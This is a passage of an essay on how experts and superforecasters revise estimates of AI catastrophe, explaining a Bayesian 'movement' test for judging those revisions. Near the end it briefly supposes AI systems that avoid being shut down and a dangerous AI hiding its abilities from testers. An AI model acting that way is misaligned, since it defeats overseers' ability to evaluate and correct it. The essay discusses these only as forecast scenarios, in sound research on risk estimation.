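The format of a question can change an estimate more than any evidence is likely to. In a related survey of the public, people who answered questions about extinction in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, and thought it would be smaller among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities. A survey that switched from percentages to odds could still show an enormous fall in p(doom) even if nobody had changed their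 mind.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a monthly panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the forecasts 264 experts and superforecasters made in the summer of 2025 with their answers to the same question in April and May 2026. The question was about how much AI will change society by 2040, not about catastrophe. People answered on a scale where credit cards are 7, electricity is 8, agriculture is 9 and the rise of humans is 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 15% of people raised their forecast by more than one point, and 11% lowered it by more than one point.

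The panel was asked about catastrophe in another wave, which defined it as more than 10% of the world's population dying within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of AI causing this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. The report doesn't compare these figures with earlier answers, so it can't show who had lowered their estimate.

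Someone who holds those two estimates, 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and considers no other pace possible would have an overall estimate of 6% if she thought the two equally likely. If she gave rapid progress only a 25% chance, her estimate would be 4%. She would therefore have good reason to lower her estimate if AI seemed to be slowing down. But in the nine months between the two surveys, the panel mostly moved towards expecting more from AI. If many experts lowered their catastrophe estimates in that period, the reason was probably something other than a slowdown, such as better safety methods or stricter laws. The comparison is loose, because the impact of AI by 2040 is not the same as the speed of its progress to 2030.

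The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about the future of the field more than once, including in the survey by Grace and colleagues, where the median was 5%. Comparing the medians from different years would not show how many researchers had lowered their estimates unless the group could match each person's answers. The median would stay the same if half the respondents went from 2% to 10% and the other half went from 10% to 2%. In the 2023 project, the sceptics' median barely moved, although ten of the eleven changed their estimates.

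### Testing revisions without knowing the reasons

Most people who lower their p(doom) never write down why, but researchers can still use the numbers alone to check whether a collection of revisions looks like learning. The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021) worked out how to do this in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. The details below come from their 2019 draft.

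Their idea is that someone who changes her mind a lot should be learning a lot, and so becoming more certain. They square each change in her estimate and call the sum of the squares "movement". They measure her uncertainty by p(1 − p), where p is her estimate. This is 0.25 when she thinks the chances are even, and zero when she is sure either way. If she follows Bayes' rule, her movement will on average equal the fall in her uncertainty.

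Suppose a woman will win a prize if two coins both land heads, so her estimate of winning starts at 25%. Her movement is the sum of the squared changes in that estimate. If the first coin lands tails, her estimate drops to 0%, and her movement is 0.25² = 0.0625. If it lands heads, her estimate rises to 50%, and the second coin then takes it to 0% or 100%, so her movement is 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. Each case happens half the time, so her average movement is 0.1875. This equals the fall in her uncertainty, which starts at 0.25 × 0.75 and ends at zero.

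The rule follows from conservation of expected evidence. For any single revision, the difference between movement and the fall in uncertainty simplifies to

(new − old)² − [old × (1 − old) − new × (1 − new)] = (2 × old − 1) × (old − new)

A person who follows Bayes' rule expects her new estimate to equal her old one on average, so the last bracket and the difference both average zero.

Now suppose a friend of Ruth's puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 30%, then 10%, then 35%, then 10% again:

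| Revision | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 10% | 0.0400 | 0.1200 |
| 10% to 35% | 0.0625 | −0.1375 |
| 35% to 10% | 0.0625 | 0.1375 |
| Total | 0.1650 | 0.1200 |

His estimate has moved 38% more than his gain in certainty would justify. In effect, he went from 10% to 35% and back without becoming any more certain.

Ruth's friend may just have been unlucky and met one alarming report that later turned out to be wrong. A single series of estimates is good evidence against someone only if it swings wildly. By Augenblick and Rabin's formula, a person who starts at 30% and follows Bayes' rule has at most a 5% chance of accumulating a movement above about 2.5. Ruth's friend would have to swing between 10% and 35% for about forty revisions before he passed that limit. The true limit is probably lower because the formula is cautious, but three revisions would still not exceed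 it.

The test becomes practical with many series of estimates. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using it only when the revisions add up to a movement of at least 3. They applied it to more than three thousand forecasters who had predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement than the gain in certainty justified. But in prices on a sports betting exchange, movement almost exactly matched the gain in certainty after they removed the most rapid changes, which looked like trading noise. *How Much Can I Make* (Brown and Chan, 2025) reports a survey of expected wages in which movement was more than five times the gain in certainty. Brown and Chan think errors in people's answers are unlikely to explain this alone.

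Excess movement can have causes other than wishful thinking. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Most news about AI is weak evidence about extinction, so the estimate of someone who reads about AI every day may move up and down too much even without wishful thinking. A person whose estimate follows her mood would also fail the test, as would someone whose belief stays the same all year but who gives different numbers to different people.

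### Why the test can miss a wish

The movement test can overlook a one-sided shift in estimates, as it does for the concerned group in the 2023 project, where six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. From their first and last estimates, the group's total movement is 0.107 and its total fall in uncertainty is 0.103, so it passes almost perfectly. These figures leave out any swings in between, and 0.107 is far below the recommended minimum of 3. But the result would be misleading even in a larger group, because the test treats falls from above and below 50% differently. A fall from above 50% counts as excess movement, because it makes a person less certain that the catastrophe will happen, while a fall from below 50% counts as too little movement. In this group, the falls of the two people who started at 60% and 65% cancelled out those of the other four.

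Ruth's fall from 20% to 12% has a movement of 0.0064 and reduces her uncertainty by 0.0544, more than eight times as much. If wishful thinking slowly pulled thousands of low estimates towards zero, it would look like people growing confident with too little movement in their estimates. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at detecting a drift towards one particular outcome.

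A smooth decline can also be reasonable. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, which he might do on any day. An observer's confidence in him rises slightly each day, with almost no movement, until he wins or makes a gaffe. Months without an incident can lower an estimate of AI catastrophe in the same way. For this reason, Augenblick and Rabin conclude that a single series of estimates can never fail the test for having too little movement.

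A simpler check for wishful thinking is to average the changes in people's estimates, counting falls as negative. Over many revisions, people who follow Bayes' rule should average a change of about zero, but the concerned group averaged −5 points. If the six who changed their estimates had each been equally likely to raise or lower them, independently of one another, the chance of all six lowering them would have been 1 in 64.

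They weren't independent, however, because they all saw the same reaction to GPT-4 in the same eight weeks. If that reaction was better news than a sensible person would have expected in March, honest updating would have lowered everyone's estimate, and so the average. Asking another thousand people in the same two months would not have helped, because they would have seen the same news. The geopolitical forecasters estimated the chances of 300 events, so good surprises about some could cancel out bad surprises about others. Estimates of p(doom) all concern the same future of AI, so surprises can't cancel out in this way.

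Following people for decades would show how their estimates respond to more surprises, although we might find out first whether AI causes a catastrophe. A quicker approach would use another of Augenblick and Rabin's findings, that forecasters who revise too much on one event tend to do so on others. We could use a person's revisions to her forecasts of elections and wars she doesn't care about as a baseline. If those forecasts are steady but her estimate of AI catastrophe swings or falls, something about AI is affecting her differently, perhaps dread or ignorance about AI.

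### Revisions that people announced in advance

The 2023 project is a start on a better test, because its participants said beforehand how some future news would change their estimates. For example, they estimated the chance that METR, an organisation that tests whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. The median estimate was 25% among concerned participants and 1% among sceptics. Such a finding would raise the concerned participants' median estimate of catastrophe from 22.9% to 30.5%, and the sceptics' from 0.1% to 0.25%.

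These figures also imply what should happen if 2030 ends without such a finding. A person who holds the concerned group's medians would have to fall to about 20.4%, since 0.25 × 30.5 + 0.75 × 20.4 = 22.9. So the good news would be worth about 2.5 points to her. If she drops to 12% in January 2031 and gives METR's silence as her reason, she will have moved more than four times as far as she said she would, and she will need another reason for the rest. (The medians come from different people, so a real test would use each person's own answers.)

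People seem able to give answers consistent enough for this. Rosenberg and colleagues collected 647 sets of such forecasts, checked whether each set was logically possible, and asked people to correct the impossible ones. Only six remained impossible. They discarded those six and another seven that were possible but looked like mistakes. We don't know how many people needed the correction, and a logically possible forecast can still be wrong.

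Advance statements can also protect people from being falsely accused of denial. Two concerned participants said that the METR finding would make them less worried. One of them, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Ume, put the chance of catastrophe at 60% and said it would fall to 3% if testers showed that AI could do all these things. Ume reasoned that a dangerous system with these abilities would probably be clever enough to hide them, so a system that openly displayed them would most likely be on our side. The argument is open to question, and Ume gave the finding only a 6% chance. But if it does happen and Ume's estimate falls as forecast, anyone who hasn't read the forecast could mistake the drop for denial.
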